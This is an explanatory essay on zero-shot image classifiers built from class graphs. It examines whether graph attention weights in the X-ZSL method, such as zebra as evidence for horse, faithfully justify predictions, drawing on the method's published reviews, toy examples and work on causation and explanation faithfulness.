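# Attention Weights as Evidence for Zero-Shot Predictions

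## Zero-shot classifiers, class graphs and attention

Zero-shot learning is the task of recognising classes for which a model has had no labelled training examples. Wang, Ye and Gupta (2018), in *Zero-shot Recognition via Semantic Embeddings and Knowledge Graphs*, illustrate it with the okapi. Someone who has never seen an okapi can find one in a set of photographs after hearing that it is a four-legged animal with zebra stripes, a brown torso and a deer-like face. An ordinary image classifier can name only the classes it was trained on, and adding another means collecting many pictures and training again.

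A zero-shot classifier is trained on labelled examples of seen classes and must then recognise unseen classes, which have none. To do this, it needs further information about how the classes relate. *Zero-shot and Few-shot Learning with Knowledge Graphs* (Chen, Geng and colleagues, 2021) traces how the preferred kind of information has changed. Around 2009 most methods used hand-made lists of visual attributes, such as stripes or hooves. From about 2013 many turned to text, which is easier to get but noisier. More recently researchers have used knowledge graphs, which store facts as triples such as (horse, has body part, tail).

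Some zero-shot systems also try to explain their predictions. They combine information from related classes using attention, which multiplies each input by a learned weight and adds the results. They then present the seen classes with the highest weights as the evidence for the prediction. Whether those classes are evidence depends a good deal on how the system builds a classifier for an unseen class.

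### Two test settings

Researchers test zero-shot models in two ways. In the standard setting, every test image belongs to an unseen class, and the model chooses only among unseen classes. In the generalised setting, test images come from both seen and unseen classes, and the model chooses among all of them. The generalised setting is closer to real use, where there is no advance information about whether an image's class is seen or unseen.

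Xian, Lampert and colleagues (2017), in *Zero-Shot Learning*, compared more than a dozen methods in both settings. One of their test datasets was Animals with Attributes 2 (AWA2), which they had assembled themselves and which has 37,322 images of 50 animals, 40 seen and 10 unseen. A method called ConSE, which averages the word vectors of the seen classes that an ordinary classifier rates most probable, got 44.5% of the unseen animals right in the standard setting. When the 40 seen animals were added to the possible answers, its accuracy on the unseen animals fell to 0.5%. A stronger method, ALE, fell from 62.5% to 14.0%. Most predictions now went to the seen classes, on which the models had trained.

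For this reason, papers usually report results in the generalised setting as a harmonic mean, H = 2su / (s + u), where s is the accuracy on seen classes and u the accuracy on unseen ones. ConSE classified 90.6% of animals from seen classes correctly. The ordinary average of its two accuracies is 46%, but their harmonic mean is 1%.

AWA2 is still a standard benchmark, and *Learning Adaptive and Visually Aligned Conditions for Generative Zero-Shot Learning* (2026) uses the same 40/10 split. On the unseen animals in the standard setting, *CAST* (2026), a method for extending existing image classifiers to new classes, reaches 60–80% with most of the classifiers and text encoders its developers tried. It reaches 22–36% on CUB, whose 200 bird species differ in much finer details.

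Classes described as unseen may not be entirely new to the system, because nearly all these systems start from an image network already trained on a large dataset that may include them. Xian and colleagues found that 6 of the 10 unseen animals in the older split of the data were among the 1,000 classes used to train the image network. On a new split without the overlap, one method's accuracy on AWA2 dropped from 80.7% to 54.1%. The problem is harder to avoid with CLIP, a widely used model trained on a huge collection of images and captions. *Rethinking Few Shot CLIP Benchmarks* (2025) points out that CLIP's training data probably included the target classes of the usual benchmarks. For such models, "unseen" can only mean that the task itself supplied no labelled examples.

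### A classifier as a weight vector

An image network turns a picture into a list of numbers, its feature vector x. For ResNet-50, a common choice, the list has 2,048 entries. The network's final layer then holds one weight vector of the same length for each class. The score of class c is the dot product of the two vectors:

s(c) = w(c) · x = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_D x_D

Here D is the number of features. A class scores highly when the image has large values for the features with large positive weights for that class. The network predicts the class with the highest score. Many networks also add a constant for each class, but this makes no important difference here.

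A classifier for one class is a vector, and adding a class to the network means adding a vector to the final layer. The network learns the vector for a seen class from labelled images. An unseen class has no labelled images, so the system has to predict its vector from other information. This predicted vector, called the unseen classifier, scores images in the same way as the others.

Doubling the length of a weight vector doubles the scores it produces, whatever its direction. Wang and colleagues therefore rescaled all their weight vectors, predicted and original, to length one, so that an unseen class would not be chosen or rejected merely because its predicted vector was long or short.

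The same view applies to later models. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), which introduced CLIP, describes the model's text encoder as a network that generates the weights of a linear classifier from the class names. *CAST* also produces weight vectors for unseen classes. The methods differ mostly in where these vectors come from.

### Predicting classifiers from a class graph

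In 2018 Wang and colleagues related unseen classes to seen ones, those with training images, through a class graph, whose nodes are classes and whose edges are relations such as "is a kind of". They took the graph from WordNet, a database of English words that links each concept to broader and narrower ones. WordNet was convenient because ImageNet, a collection of 14 million images in about 21,000 classes, already organizes its classes by it. The graph had about 30,000 nodes, of which only 1,000 were seen classes. The researchers dropped the direction of the original edges, which ran from narrower to broader classes.

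They adapted a type of neural network that Kipf and Welling (2016) developed in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks* for problems such as sorting scientific papers by topic when only a few have labels.

Each node starts with a word vector for its class name, a list of 300 numbers that an earlier program, GloVe, computed from how words occur together in Wikipedia. If a name has several words, the node starts with the average of their vectors.

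The network then updates all the nodes at once, layer by layer. If X is a table with one row per class, a layer computes

Z = ÂXW

and applies a simple non-linear function to the result. The matrix W holds the numbers that training adjusts, and it is the same for every class. (It is not to be confused with the weight vector w of a single class.) The matrix  encodes the graph. Its entry for two classes is zero unless an edge joins them, so multiplying by  mixes each class's vector with those of its neighbours and nobody else's.

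There are several ways to set the non-zero entries. Kipf and Welling counted each node as a neighbour of itself and scaled every edge down according to how many neighbours its two ends have. Kampffmeyer, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Rethinking Knowledge Graph Propagation for Zero-Shot Learning*, used a plain average and found that it made almost no difference to accuracy. For a single class i, with vectors now written as columns, the plain average is

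hᵢ′ = σ( (1/nᵢ) Σⱼ W hⱼ )

where the sum runs over the nᵢ neighbours of i (including i itself) and σ is the non-linear function.

Wang and colleagues stacked six such layers, so a class's final vector can depend on classes up to six edges away. The last layer outputs the predicted classifier for each class, a vector ŵ with one entry for each feature of the image network.

Training compares the predictions with classifiers that already exist. The image network had learned the 1,000 seen classes from labelled pictures, so its final layer holds a weight vector wᵢ for each of them. Training adjusts the matrices W to reduce the squared error over these m seen classes, which up to a constant factor is

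L = (1/m) Σᵢ ‖ŵᵢ − wᵢ‖²

The unseen classes contribute nothing to this sum because they have no wᵢ to compare with. But the same matrices act on every node, so training on the seen classes also changes the output for the unseen ones. After training, one reads off the vectors at the unseen nodes. This stage uses word vectors, the graph and the weight vectors of the seen classes, but no images.

The results were a clear advance at the time. On roughly 1,500 unseen ImageNet classes within two edges of a seen class, the highest-scoring class was correct for 19.8% of images. On all of the roughly 20,000 unseen classes, it was correct for 1.8%. When the 1,000 seen classes were added as possible answers, the 19.8% fell to 9.7%. Wang and colleagues call this last test generalised, but their test images still came only from unseen classes, whereas generalised tests usually include images from seen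 classes too.

The method's accuracy depends on the graph's edges. In a smaller experiment with 88 unseen classes and a different knowledge graph, the method got 10.8% right. With the edges rewired at random, it got 1.0% right, about the same as guessing.

Six layers may not have been a good idea. Kampffmeyer and colleagues argued that repeated averaging makes the vectors of connected classes increasingly alike, which is unhelpful when the aim is to predict a distinct classifier for each. In their tests, a network with one hidden layer scored 24.8% on the two-edge task, and a network with three scored 23.9%. Wang and colleagues had found the opposite: accuracy on the 88 classes doubled between two layers and six, but they had also changed the layers' width. The later comparison held the width fixed and is the better guide, although the drop it found is small. Kampffmeyer and colleagues also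 connected each class directly to all its ancestors and descendants in the hierarchy, which, together with some retraining of the image network, raised the score to 26.6%.

### Graph attention

In a graph convolution, the graph's structure determines how much weight each neighbour gets. If a class has three neighbours and the layer takes a plain average, each gets a weight of one third, however relevant it is. *Graph Attention Networks* (Veličković, Cucurull and colleagues, 2017) replaced these fixed weights with learned ones.

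First it computes a score for each neighbour j of class i:

eᵢⱼ = LeakyReLU( aᵀ[W hᵢ ‖ W hⱼ] )

The symbol ‖ means joining the two transformed vectors end to end into one vector. The layer takes the dot product of that vector with a learned vector a, which is the same for every pair of classes. LeakyReLU leaves a positive result unchanged and multiplies a negative one by 0.2.

Then it turns the scores into weights with the softmax function:

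αᵢⱼ = exp(eᵢⱼ) / Σₖ exp(eᵢₖ)

The sum in the denominator runs over all the neighbours of i, so the weights, called attention weights, are positive and add up to one. They depend only on the differences between scores. A neighbour whose score is one point higher than another's gets about 2.7 times the weight, whether the scores are 1 and 0 or 101 and 100.

Finally the layer adds up the neighbours' transformed vectors, each multiplied by its weight:

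hᵢ′ = σ( Σⱼ αᵢⱼ W hⱼ )

The only change from the plain average is that αᵢⱼ replaces 1/nᵢ. Two neighbours of class i can now have different weights, which depend on the vectors of the classes involved. The layer's output is still a weighted sum of the transformed vectors of the classes joined to i by an edge (and, in the original design, of i itself).

A network usually has more than one set of attention weights. In each layer, Veličković and colleagues ran several attention computations side by side, each with its own W and a, and joined or averaged the results. Each layer also has its own weights.

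Kampffmeyer and colleagues built a network that learns one weight for each distance in the graph, so parents count differently from grandparents, but every class shares the same weights. They also tried full graph attention, which was slightly less accurate.

Veličković and colleagues also suggested in passing that analysing the learned attention weights "may lead to benefits in interpretability". *Human-centric Transfer Learning Explanation via Knowledge Graph* (2019) applied this idea to zero-shot learning. It used a graph attention network to predict classifiers for unseen classes, and used the network's attention weights to pick out seen classes as evidence. Graph attention is still used alongside newer models. In *When Prompts Ignore Structure* (2026), Sodha, Sharma and colleagues run it over a graph of classes and their attributes to choose which attributes to mention in CLIP's text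 prompts.

### A toy example

Suppose, as an invented example, that the unseen class is Serval, a spotted African wild cat, and its three seen neighbours are Cat, Cheetah and Lion. Images have only two features, so every classifier is a pair of numbers. The model has one layer and one set of attention weights. The example leaves out Serval's own vector, the final non-linear function and the rescaling to length one. It also joins the four animals directly, whereas WordNet would connect them through broader categories.

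Suppose training has produced these scores and transformed vectors:

| Seen neighbour | Score | Attention weight | Transformed vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 2 | 0.665 | (0.2, 0.1) |
| Cheetah | 1 | 0.245 | (2, 1) |
| Lion | 0 | 0.090 | (−1, 2) |

Each weight in the third column is the exponential of its score divided by the sum of all three exponentials. The exponentials of 2, 1 and 0 are about 7.389, 2.718 and 1, which add up to 11.107.

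A plain average of the three vectors would give Serval the classifier (0.40, 1.03). With attention, it is

0.665 × (0.2, 0.1) + 0.245 × (2, 1) + 0.090 × (−1, 2) ≈ (0.53, 0.49).

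## How high-attention seen classes are chosen as evidence

Anyone explaining the Serval classifier by its attention weights would name Cat first, with two thirds of the weight, and probably Cheetah second. X-ZSL (for "zero-shot learning explanation"), which Yuxia Geng, Jiaoyan Chen and colleagues developed between 2019 and 2021, produces such explanations automatically. Their running example is the serval, which has a cat-like face and a cheetah-like body. They call a seen class impressive when its attention weight for an unseen class is high. The impressive seen classes are the evidence for the classifier that the system predicts for that unseen class.

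Geng, Chen and colleagues first sketched X-ZSL in *Human-centric Transfer Learning Explanation via Knowledge Graph*, a short abstract without experiments. They then described a full version and tested it on animal classes in *Explainable Zero-shot Learning via Attentive Graph Convolutional Network and Knowledge Graphs*. They make the strong claim that the attention weights "detect the most contributing seen classes in feature transfer". *Semantic Web* published the article in 2021 after three rounds of review. The reviews are public, and two of the reviewers, Dagmar Gromann and Michael Cochez, asked about the steps on which the explanations depend.

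X-ZSL has two parts. A zero-shot classifier with attention supplies the impressive seen classes. An explanation generator then looks up what those classes have in common with the unseen class and describes it in English.

### Picking the impressive classes

Geng and colleagues, like Wang and colleagues, take their class graph from WordNet. They match each class to a WordNet entry and include the hierarchy around it, so the graph has many more nodes than there are animals to recognise. One graph in their first submission had 3,969 nodes for 950 classes, and Cochez asked where the rest had come from. Broader categories must account for some of them. "Equine", for example, is a node next to the horse, but it cannot serve as evidence because it is not a seen class. A class's closest neighbours in the graph may all be categories of this sort.

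The 2019 version used a graph attention network, with the formula for αᵢⱼ given above. Chen and colleagues describe the journal version as using ordinary graph convolutions first, then an attention layer that calculates how important different seen classes are to an unseen class. This makes the weights easier to interpret, because there is no need to choose between or merge weights from several layers.

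The journal version also leaves out a class's attention to itself, which the original graph attention layer includes. While reviewing the second submission by Geng and colleagues, Cochez noticed that the layer computed a class's new vector from its neighbours alone, and asked, "Is that intentional? Why?" He accepted the next version, but his review does not record the answer.

The omission changes the weights. Suppose that in the Serval example the class did attend to itself, with a score of 2, the same as Cat's. The four weights would then be:

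| Class | Weight without Serval itself | Weight with Serval itself |
|---|---|---|
| Serval | – | 0.399 |
| Cat | 0.665 | 0.399 |
| Cheetah | 0.245 | 0.147 |
| Lion | 0.090 | 0.054 |

The seen classes keep the same order and ratios, but each has lost 40% of its weight. Serval should arguably be left out, since an explanation can hardly cite it as evidence for itself. But leaving it out does not remove its word vector from the calculation. The earlier layers mix each class's vector with those of its neighbours before the attention layer runs, so Serval's vector may still contribute through Cat's.

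The attention layer outputs a vector that serves as the predicted classifier. Both reviewers had trouble with this because the article called the vector a feature vector in one place and a classifier in another. Cochez guessed that the vector never enters the image network and that the system only uses it at the end, in a dot product with the image's features. Classifier prediction works this way in the design by Wang and colleagues that X-ZSL builds on. This probably also explains why each node has as many as 2,048 numbers, which Cochez had asked about, since a ResNet-50 classifier has that length.

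### How high is high attention?

*Human-centric Transfer Learning Explanation via Knowledge Graph* specifies only that seen classes with "high attention weights" become evidence. It gives neither a minimum weight nor a number of classes to keep.

The two rules can give quite different explanations. With a minimum weight of 0.2, Serval has two impressive classes, Cat and Cheetah, but with a minimum of 0.3 it has only Cat. If the system keeps the top three classes instead, the evidence is Cat, Cheetah and Lion, even though Lion has only 9% of the weight. If Serval attends to itself, as in the last column of the table, a minimum of 0.2 leaves only Cat, although nothing about the seen classes has changed.

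A fixed minimum also affects classes differently depending on how many neighbours they have. The weights add up to one, so the average weight is 0.33 with three neighbours and 0.02 with fifty. With fifty, there may be no class that reaches 0.2, even if some weights are clearly larger than others. Keeping the top few has the opposite problem because it always produces evidence, even when all the weights are nearly equal and the attention layer has done little more than take an average.

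In the first round of review, Gromann asked Geng and colleagues what the system does when there is no impressive seen class. With a fixed minimum weight, this could happen to any unseen class whose weights are spread thinly. With a top-k rule, it could happen only to a class that has no seen class within reach. Her later reviews do not mention the question again or quote a reply.

Cochez also asked whether the method would still work if the useful classes were two or five steps away in WordNet. In the datasets of the first submission, every unseen class was one step from a seen class, and he expected the impressive class to be one step away most of the time. The worry is fair, because if the evidence is nearly always that close, a much simpler program without attention could produce most of the same explanations by naming the nearest seen class in the hierarchy. To show that the attention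 weights add something, one would want cases where a more distant class gets a higher weight than a close one, and some reason to think it should. The reviews contain no reply to this question either.

### Finding shared facts

After X-ZSL has the impressive classes, it doesn't use the attention weights again. The explanation generator starts from a pair such as Serval and Cat and searches for facts about the two animals. In the journal version, it can search DBpedia, a knowledge graph that volunteers and software have extracted from Wikipedia, and the group's own Attribute Graph, which lists visual and other characteristics of each animal.

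To use DBpedia, the generator must match each class name to an entry. The 2019 abstract proposes doing this with DBpedia's lookup service, which searches an index of entry descriptions, and gives the matches for Cat and Cheetah as examples. Names can be ambiguous (a seal may be an animal or a stamp), and some matches are wrong. Geng and colleagues wrote in their first submission that they had removed a wrong match. Gromann asked whether they had done this by hand, and whether anyone applying the method in another field would also have to check all the matches.

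For the Attribute Graph, the generator uses association rules, a technique that shops use to find goods that customers buy together in one basket. Here each attribute is a basket, and the animals that have the attribute are the goods in it. The support of a rule from zebra to horse is the share of all attributes that both animals have, and its confidence is the share of the zebra's attributes that the horse also has.

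Suppose the graph has 40 attributes, the zebra has 20 of them, and the horse has 16 of those 20. The rule from zebra to horse then has a support of 16/40, or 40%, and a confidence of 16/20, or 80%. The explanation uses the 16 shared attributes as evidence. Confidence depends on the rule's direction. If the horse has 32 attributes in all, the rule from horse to zebra has a confidence of 16/32, or 50%.

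The task may not need association rules. Geng and colleagues justified them by the large number of combinations to search, but Cochez doubted that this applied to datasets of their size. He has a point for a single pair of animals, because the shared attributes are just those on both lists. Association rules are more useful when the system searches through sets of several classes, or when it needs a cut-off for how much two classes must share.

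Classes can share too many attributes to list in a readable sentence. When they shared more than ten, the first version picked ten at random. In the invented example, each of the 16 attributes would have a 5 in 8 chance of appearing, and two runs of the program could give different reasons for the same classifier. Cochez suggested choosing the attributes that best distinguish the animals from other classes. In the second submission, Geng and colleagues conceded that representative characteristics might be left out when there were more than ten attributes.

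DBpedia stores its facts as triples, and the generator retrieves them with the query language SPARQL. The simplest match is two triples with the same relation and the same object. For example, Cheetah and Serval are both subclasses of Felinae, so they share an ancestor. The article also has looser patterns. One connects two classes through an intermediate entity, and in others the two classes have different relations to the same thing. Gromann asked whether results from these patterns were reliable, and they may well not be. One animal could have India as its habitat and another could be the emblem of an Indian state, but their link through India would be no evidence of how either looks.

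### What the classifier had to work with

In the journal version, the classifier predicts the weight vectors from WordNet and word vectors. Only the explanation generator uses the Attribute Graph and DBpedia, and it does so afterwards. Geng and colleagues count this as an advantage over other explainable methods, because the generator does not change the classifier and so cannot make it less accurate.

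But it also means that an attribute can appear in the explanation without having played any part in the prediction. If X-ZSL produces the sentence that the serval and the cat both have sharp ears, the sentence describes the animals, and the attribute list behind it had no effect on the Serval classifier. The classifier may still respond to sharp ears, since the weight vectors of the seen classes come from photographs in which ears are visible. Finding that out would require testing the classifier itself, for example with the earlier method of Selvaraju and colleagues, which links attributes to individual neurons.

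The group had originally planned a closer connection between the knowledge graph and the classifier. In its 2019 abstract, it proposed turning some properties from the knowledge graph into extra nodes of the class graph, so that the classifier would receive them as input. The group expected this to improve accuracy and provide additional evidence. Cochez recommended a similar change when he reviewed the article. He pointed out that a knowledge graph might record that a dromedary has one hump, which would help a classifier greatly and can't be worked out from the WordNet hierarchy.

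Later results suggest that he was right about accuracy. In *K-ZSL*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2021) assembled several zero-shot datasets with matching knowledge graphs and ran Wang and colleagues' graph convolution method on three of them. The method was more accurate on all three when the graph included attributes and other facts than when it held only the class hierarchy. The gain was largest on Animals with Attributes (AwA), whose classes are further apart in the hierarchy. X-ZSL explanations would be better supported with a graph of this kind, because the shared attributes could at least have influenced the classifier.

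The 2019 abstract also describes an explanation method for a different problem, and that method does test its evidence. The problem is to forecast flight delays by reusing a network that was trained on another airline or route. A transfer is positive if the reused network does better than one trained on the new route alone. A fact shared by the old and new routes, such as a departure airport in the eastern United States, counts as evidence only if its presence correlates with positive transfers over many cases, and the correlation must be statistically significant and exceed a threshold. The abstract requires no such test for the facts offered for zero-shot predictions, which need only be true of both classes.

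### Horse and zebra

In the last step, X-ZSL puts the facts into sentences using hand-written templates with gaps for the names of the classes and the facts they share. Geng and colleagues published two complete examples in *K-ZSL*. In one, from AwA, the unseen class is the horse and the evidence is the zebra. In the other, from ImNet-A, the unseen class is the roseate spoonbill, a pink wading bird, and the evidence is the spoonbill. ImNet-A is a dataset the group drew from ImageNet, with 28 seen and 52 unseen animals.

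Each explanation opens with a general statement that the zebra supports the prediction for images of horses. The generator then adds details from whichever knowledge source it has. The third source in the table, ConceptNet, is a large knowledge graph of everyday facts.

| Source of the facts | Horse, supported by zebra | Roseate spoonbill, supported by spoonbill |
|---|---|---|
| Class hierarchy | Both are equines | The roseate spoonbill is a kind of spoonbill |
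| Attributes | Both have long legs and a tail, are furry and live in groups | Both have long thin legs and similar bills and live in water |
| ConceptNet | Both are herd animals and have eyes | Both are birds |

The zebra is a sensible choice of evidence for the horse, since a person who had never seen a horse would learn something from the comparison. The two classes are not directly connected in the WordNet hierarchy, and the shortest path between them goes through "equine". An attention layer restricted to direct neighbours in that hierarchy could not have given the zebra any weight, so either the layer covers a wider set of classes or the graph has additional links.

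The spoonbill example is less impressive because the seen class, spoonbill, is just the broader category that includes the unseen class, roseate spoonbill. The group built ImNet-A so that its unseen classes are one step from seen classes in the hierarchy. This example fits well with Cochez's suspicion that the evidence would mostly be the nearest class.

The quality of the details varies with their source. The shared category is short and informative. The attributes give a reader something to look for in a picture, and for the AwA animals they come from expert annotations. For ImNet-A, the group had to make its own annotations. Volunteers looked at 25 images of each class and assigned it three to six attributes, and three people reviewed each class and voted. Much also depends on the wording. The roseate spoonbill's entry is "white long flat and wider bill", and the other spoonbill's is the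 same without "white". An exact comparison would not match these entries, but the explanation describes the bills as similar.

ConceptNet supplies about three quarters of the 14,112 triples in the AwA knowledge graph and 91% of the 10,461 in the one for ImNet-A, but it adds little in these two examples. The attributes already included the fact that horses live in herds, and having eyes does not particularly link the horse to the zebra. Geng and colleagues conclude from the examples that every source can contribute something positive. This seems to overrate ConceptNet's contribution, and two examples are limited evidence. A separate question is whether even the better facts distinguish a horse from, say, a deer.

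The zebra supports the horse in every row of the table, and only the facts change. Removing the attributes and keeping the hierarchy would give a different explanation of the same classifier. For a given set of facts, the explanation is the same for every picture classified as a horse, because the attention weights come from the class graph and not from the image. If the classifier mistakes a cow for a horse, X-ZSL can only offer the same zebra, long legs and tail. The evidence therefore concerns how the system arrived at its horse classifier, not why that classifier fired on a particular photograph.

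### Accuracy and the missing seen classes

Geng and colleagues tested the article's version on two sets of animal pictures, one from ImageNet and one from AwA, and reported better accuracy than earlier methods. The improvement seems to have been small. In the first round of reviews, Gromann described the classifier as "(marginally)" outperforming other methods, and asked where the results showed the dramatic improvement on ImageNet claimed in the text.

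It is also unclear whether attention should make this type of classifier more accurate. When Kampffmeyer and colleagues added graph attention to their network with one hidden layer, its score on the two-edge ImageNet task fell from 24.8% to 24.1%, and adding a second hidden layer lowered it to 23.3%. X-ZSL arranges its layers differently and uses a different set of animals, so it could still benefit from attention.

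A bigger dispute arose because the article used only the standard setting, where the test pictures include no seen animals. Cochez objected in the first round that a real system also receives pictures of the animals it was trained on. Geng and colleagues replied, in a passage he quotes in his second review, that they wanted to study transfer from seen to unseen classes and that the standard setting was enough for that. For the generalised setting, they suggested a two-stage system as future work. It would first decide whether a picture shows a seen or an unseen animal, then pass it to an ordinary classifier if seen or a zero-shot one if unseen.

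Cochez agreed that an experiment on transfer alone was justified, but still saw "a strict need to evaluate with the known classes in place". He also thought two stages were unnecessary because the system could score seen and unseen classes the same way. He expected much worse results, and wanted to know whether the mistakes were spread evenly or were mostly confusions between seen and unseen classes.

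This matters more for X-ZSL than for most zero-shot systems, because the class it cites as evidence for a prediction may also be the likeliest wrong answer. In the generalised setting, a horse can be misclassified as a zebra because "zebra" is an allowed answer, which it is not in the standard setting. If the horse classifier depends heavily on the zebra classifier, their weight vectors may be quite similar, and the zebra's has the advantage of being learned from real photographs of zebras. Zebra could therefore be the class that most often outscores horse on images of horses. A two-stage system that first decides whether the animal is new would avoid some of these comparisons, but that decision would need its own explanation, which the attention weights between classes could not provide.

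Seen classes interfere more with some methods than with others. In *K-ZSL*, Geng and colleagues report results on AwA for two other methods, averaged over several kinds of background knowledge. DeViSE, which maps images into a space of class vectors, had a standard accuracy of 35.89% but a harmonic mean of only 6.25%. OntoZSL, which generates artificial image features for the unseen classes and trains on them, had a standard accuracy of 49.33% and a harmonic mean of 44.43%.

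Geng and colleagues added an experiment to the third submission, and Cochez recommended acceptance. He called the experiment very valuable "although showing a limitation of the proposed method". His review gives no figures for the size of the drop.

### How people rated the explanations

Geng and colleagues used several automatic measures and also asked people to rate the explanations for readability and rationality (how much sense they made). The reviews don't include the number of raters or the rating scale. After the first round, Gromann asked what the raters' first language was, which matters when judging how readable English sentences are.

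The reviews also don't make clear how many unseen classes received evidence. Gromann quotes the phrase "49.2% of unseen classes learn their classifiers" from the second submission, but only to object that classes do not learn anything. The figure may be the share of unseen classes for which the system found impressive seen classes. If so, X-ZSL provided no evidence for about half of the unseen classes, but the quoted phrase is not enough to confirm this.

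The first two versions of the abstract promised "high quality explanations", but the ratings were middling. Gromann, who was also the editor responsible for the article, wrote in the second round that she was not sure the human evaluation supported the claim. She read Geng and colleagues' results as showing medium readability and good to medium rationality.

Even excellent ratings would have shown only that the explanations were plausible, not that they were faithful, meaning that they correctly described how the model reached its output. A rater can judge whether comparing a horse to a zebra makes sense without knowing anything about the classifier, and would presumably give the same answer if the attention weights had been random and the zebra had been selected by chance. Geng and colleagues replaced "high quality" with "promising" in the abstract of the accepted article.

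## What it takes for a seen class to justify a prediction

The sentence "zebra supports the prediction of horse" sounds like one claim, but it can mean several things. A person who rates the comparison as sensible is checking one of them, and a researcher who deletes the zebra from the class graph is checking another. There are at least four readings:

- the zebra's vector went into the horse classifier (the ingredient reading);
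- the horse classifier would have been different without the zebra (the dependence reading);
- the zebra is a good reason to trust the horse classifier (the trust reading);
- a person finds the zebra a convincing reason (the persuasion reading).

X-ZSL's explanations tend to mix accounts of how the classifier came about with reasons to think the transfer sensible. For example, *Human-centric Transfer Learning Explanation via Knowledge Graph* says that Cat and Cheetah play an important role in transferring features to Serval, and that they share the ancestor Felinae. The first claim is about how the classifier came about, while the second is a fact about cats, offered as a reason to trust the transfer.

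The abstract calls the whole explanation a justification, and its stated aim is to show why the predicted model is "reasonable". *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) defines a justification as an account of why a decision is good, which need not describe how the decision was actually made. In a draft of the journal article, however, Geng and colleagues also want specialists to learn from the explanations which features help an unseen class, so that they can add useful features and remove bad ones. That requires the dependence reading, because a specialist who removes a feature expects the removal to have an effect.

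### A horse with two neighbours

In another invented example, Horse is an unseen class with two seen neighbours, Zebra with an attention weight of 0.6 and Donkey with 0.4. Each classifier has two numbers, one for a horse-like shape and one for stripes. As in the Serval example, there is one layer, with no final non-linear function and no rescaling. If we remove a neighbour, the softmax redistributes its weight among the rest.

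Suppose Zebra and Donkey both have the transformed vector (2, 0), with weights of 0.6 and 0.4. The horse classifier is then 0.6 × (2, 0) + 0.4 × (2, 0) = (2, 0). Without Zebra, Donkey gets all the weight and the classifier is still (2, 0), so the classifier did not depend on Zebra even though Zebra had the higher weight.

Philosophers know this problem from cases such as two stones hitting a window together when either alone would have broken it. Hall argues in *Two Concepts of Causation* that "cause" covers two relations. These are dependence, where the effect would not have happened without the cause, and production, where the cause helps bring the effect about. Each stone helps produce the broken window, although the window would have broken without it.

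One event can also depend on another that did not produce it. In an example Hall discusses, heavy rain in April saves a forest from burning in May, and lightning sets it alight in June. The June fire depended on the rain, because without it the forest would already have burned, but the rain did not produce the fire. Something similar can happen in a class graph. Suppose Zebra has no edge to Horse, so its vector never enters the sum. Zebra is still a seen class, and training adjusts the shared matrices to fit its classifier along with all the others. Training again without the zebra would probably give different matrices and therefore a different horse classifier. "Without the zebra" can thus mean either deleting Zebra from the sum in a finished model or training a new model that never had it.

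The ingredient reading is also very easy to satisfy. Softmax weights are always positive, so every neighbour of Horse is an ingredient of its classifier, even one with a weight of 0.001. Hall similarly notes that a full list of a fire's causes includes the oxygen and the dry wood as well as the lightning. In *Making a Contribution and Making a Difference*, McDonnell distinguishes this inclusive notion of a cause from a selective one that takes account of what people consider relevant. X-ZSL needs the selective notion and uses the attention weights to select among the neighbours.

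If the vectors are instead (1, 3) for Zebra and (2, 0) for Donkey, the horse classifier becomes (1.4, 1.8). A picture of a horse, with features (1, 0), scores 1.4, while a picture of an okapi with a similar shape and some stripes, (1, 1), scores 3.2. Without Zebra, both would score 2. Zebra's contribution to the classifier has a large effect, but it makes the scores worse and gives nobody a reason to trust the classifier.

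A class that had no part in building a classifier can also provide a good reason to trust it. If someone built a horse classifier without zebra data and found that it scored photographs of zebras far above photographs of pigs, that would be some reason to trust it on horses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) describes a related distinction between normative reasons, which favour an action, and motivating reasons, for which someone acts. A classifier has no motives, but the reasons to trust it can likewise differ from what produced it.

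*Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) observes that the usual reason for trusting a model is its accuracy on labelled test data. A zero-shot benchmark has labelled test images of an unseen class such as horses, but people who use a zero-shot classifier in practice usually do so because they have no such images. They need another reason to trust it, perhaps its record on other unseen classes that resemble a seen class just as closely.

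How persuasive a seen class is may not match how well it meets the other criteria. The zebra would persuade most people even if its attention weight were zero. If deleting the moose ruined the horse classifier, the moose would matter a great deal, but many readers would still find it an odd reason.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process. The persuasion reading is about plausibility, while the ingredient and dependence readings are about faithfulness because both concern what happened inside the model.

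Jacovi and Goldberg consider it dangerous to confuse plausibility with faithfulness. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and believes the explanation reflects how the model reached the prediction. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, it may be worse than none. They also argue that people should have no part in evaluating faithfulness, because anyone who could tell whether an explanation matched the model would already understand the model and not need the explanation. They don't accept that a model is interpretable just because someone designed it to be. One of their examples is attention, which had a reputation for being interpretable until experiments cast doubt on it.

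The trust reading fits neither definition. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a program that highlights random content words when a text classifier is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon make better decisions, because sensible-looking highlights would go with correct answers. But the highlights would be a false description of the model. So even if an explanation helps users decide when to trust a model, it may not be faithful to that model.

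Jacovi and Goldberg want researchers to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree. An explanation is simpler than the model, so it loses information and will differ from what the model does on some inputs. If a single counterexample were enough to reject a method, every method would fail. They call strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn" and argue that it would be more useful to know for which models, tasks or inputs a method is faithful enough to rely on. For class graphs, this might mean that attention weights are a fair guide for animals with many close relatives among the seen classes but a poor one for the rest.

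This seems right, but measuring degrees of faithfulness requires a scale, and Jacovi and Goldberg left the choice of one to future work. There is still no agreed scale. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) shows that common measures can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. Two such measures are sufficiency, which checks that the model's score holds up when only the cited evidence is kept, and comprehensiveness, which checks that the score falls when that evidence is removed. In the example with identical vectors, Zebra passes the sufficiency test perfectly, because Zebra alone gives the same horse classifier. It fails the comprehensiveness test completely, because the classifier is also the same without it.

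Shanklin and colleagues conclude that faithfulness is incompletely specified. An explanation can be accurate only with respect to a definite claim, and a list of important inputs could mean either that the output depends on them or that they are enough to produce it. The choice between these claims has to be based on how the explanation will be used. For example, dependence matters more to someone who wants to repair a horse classifier.

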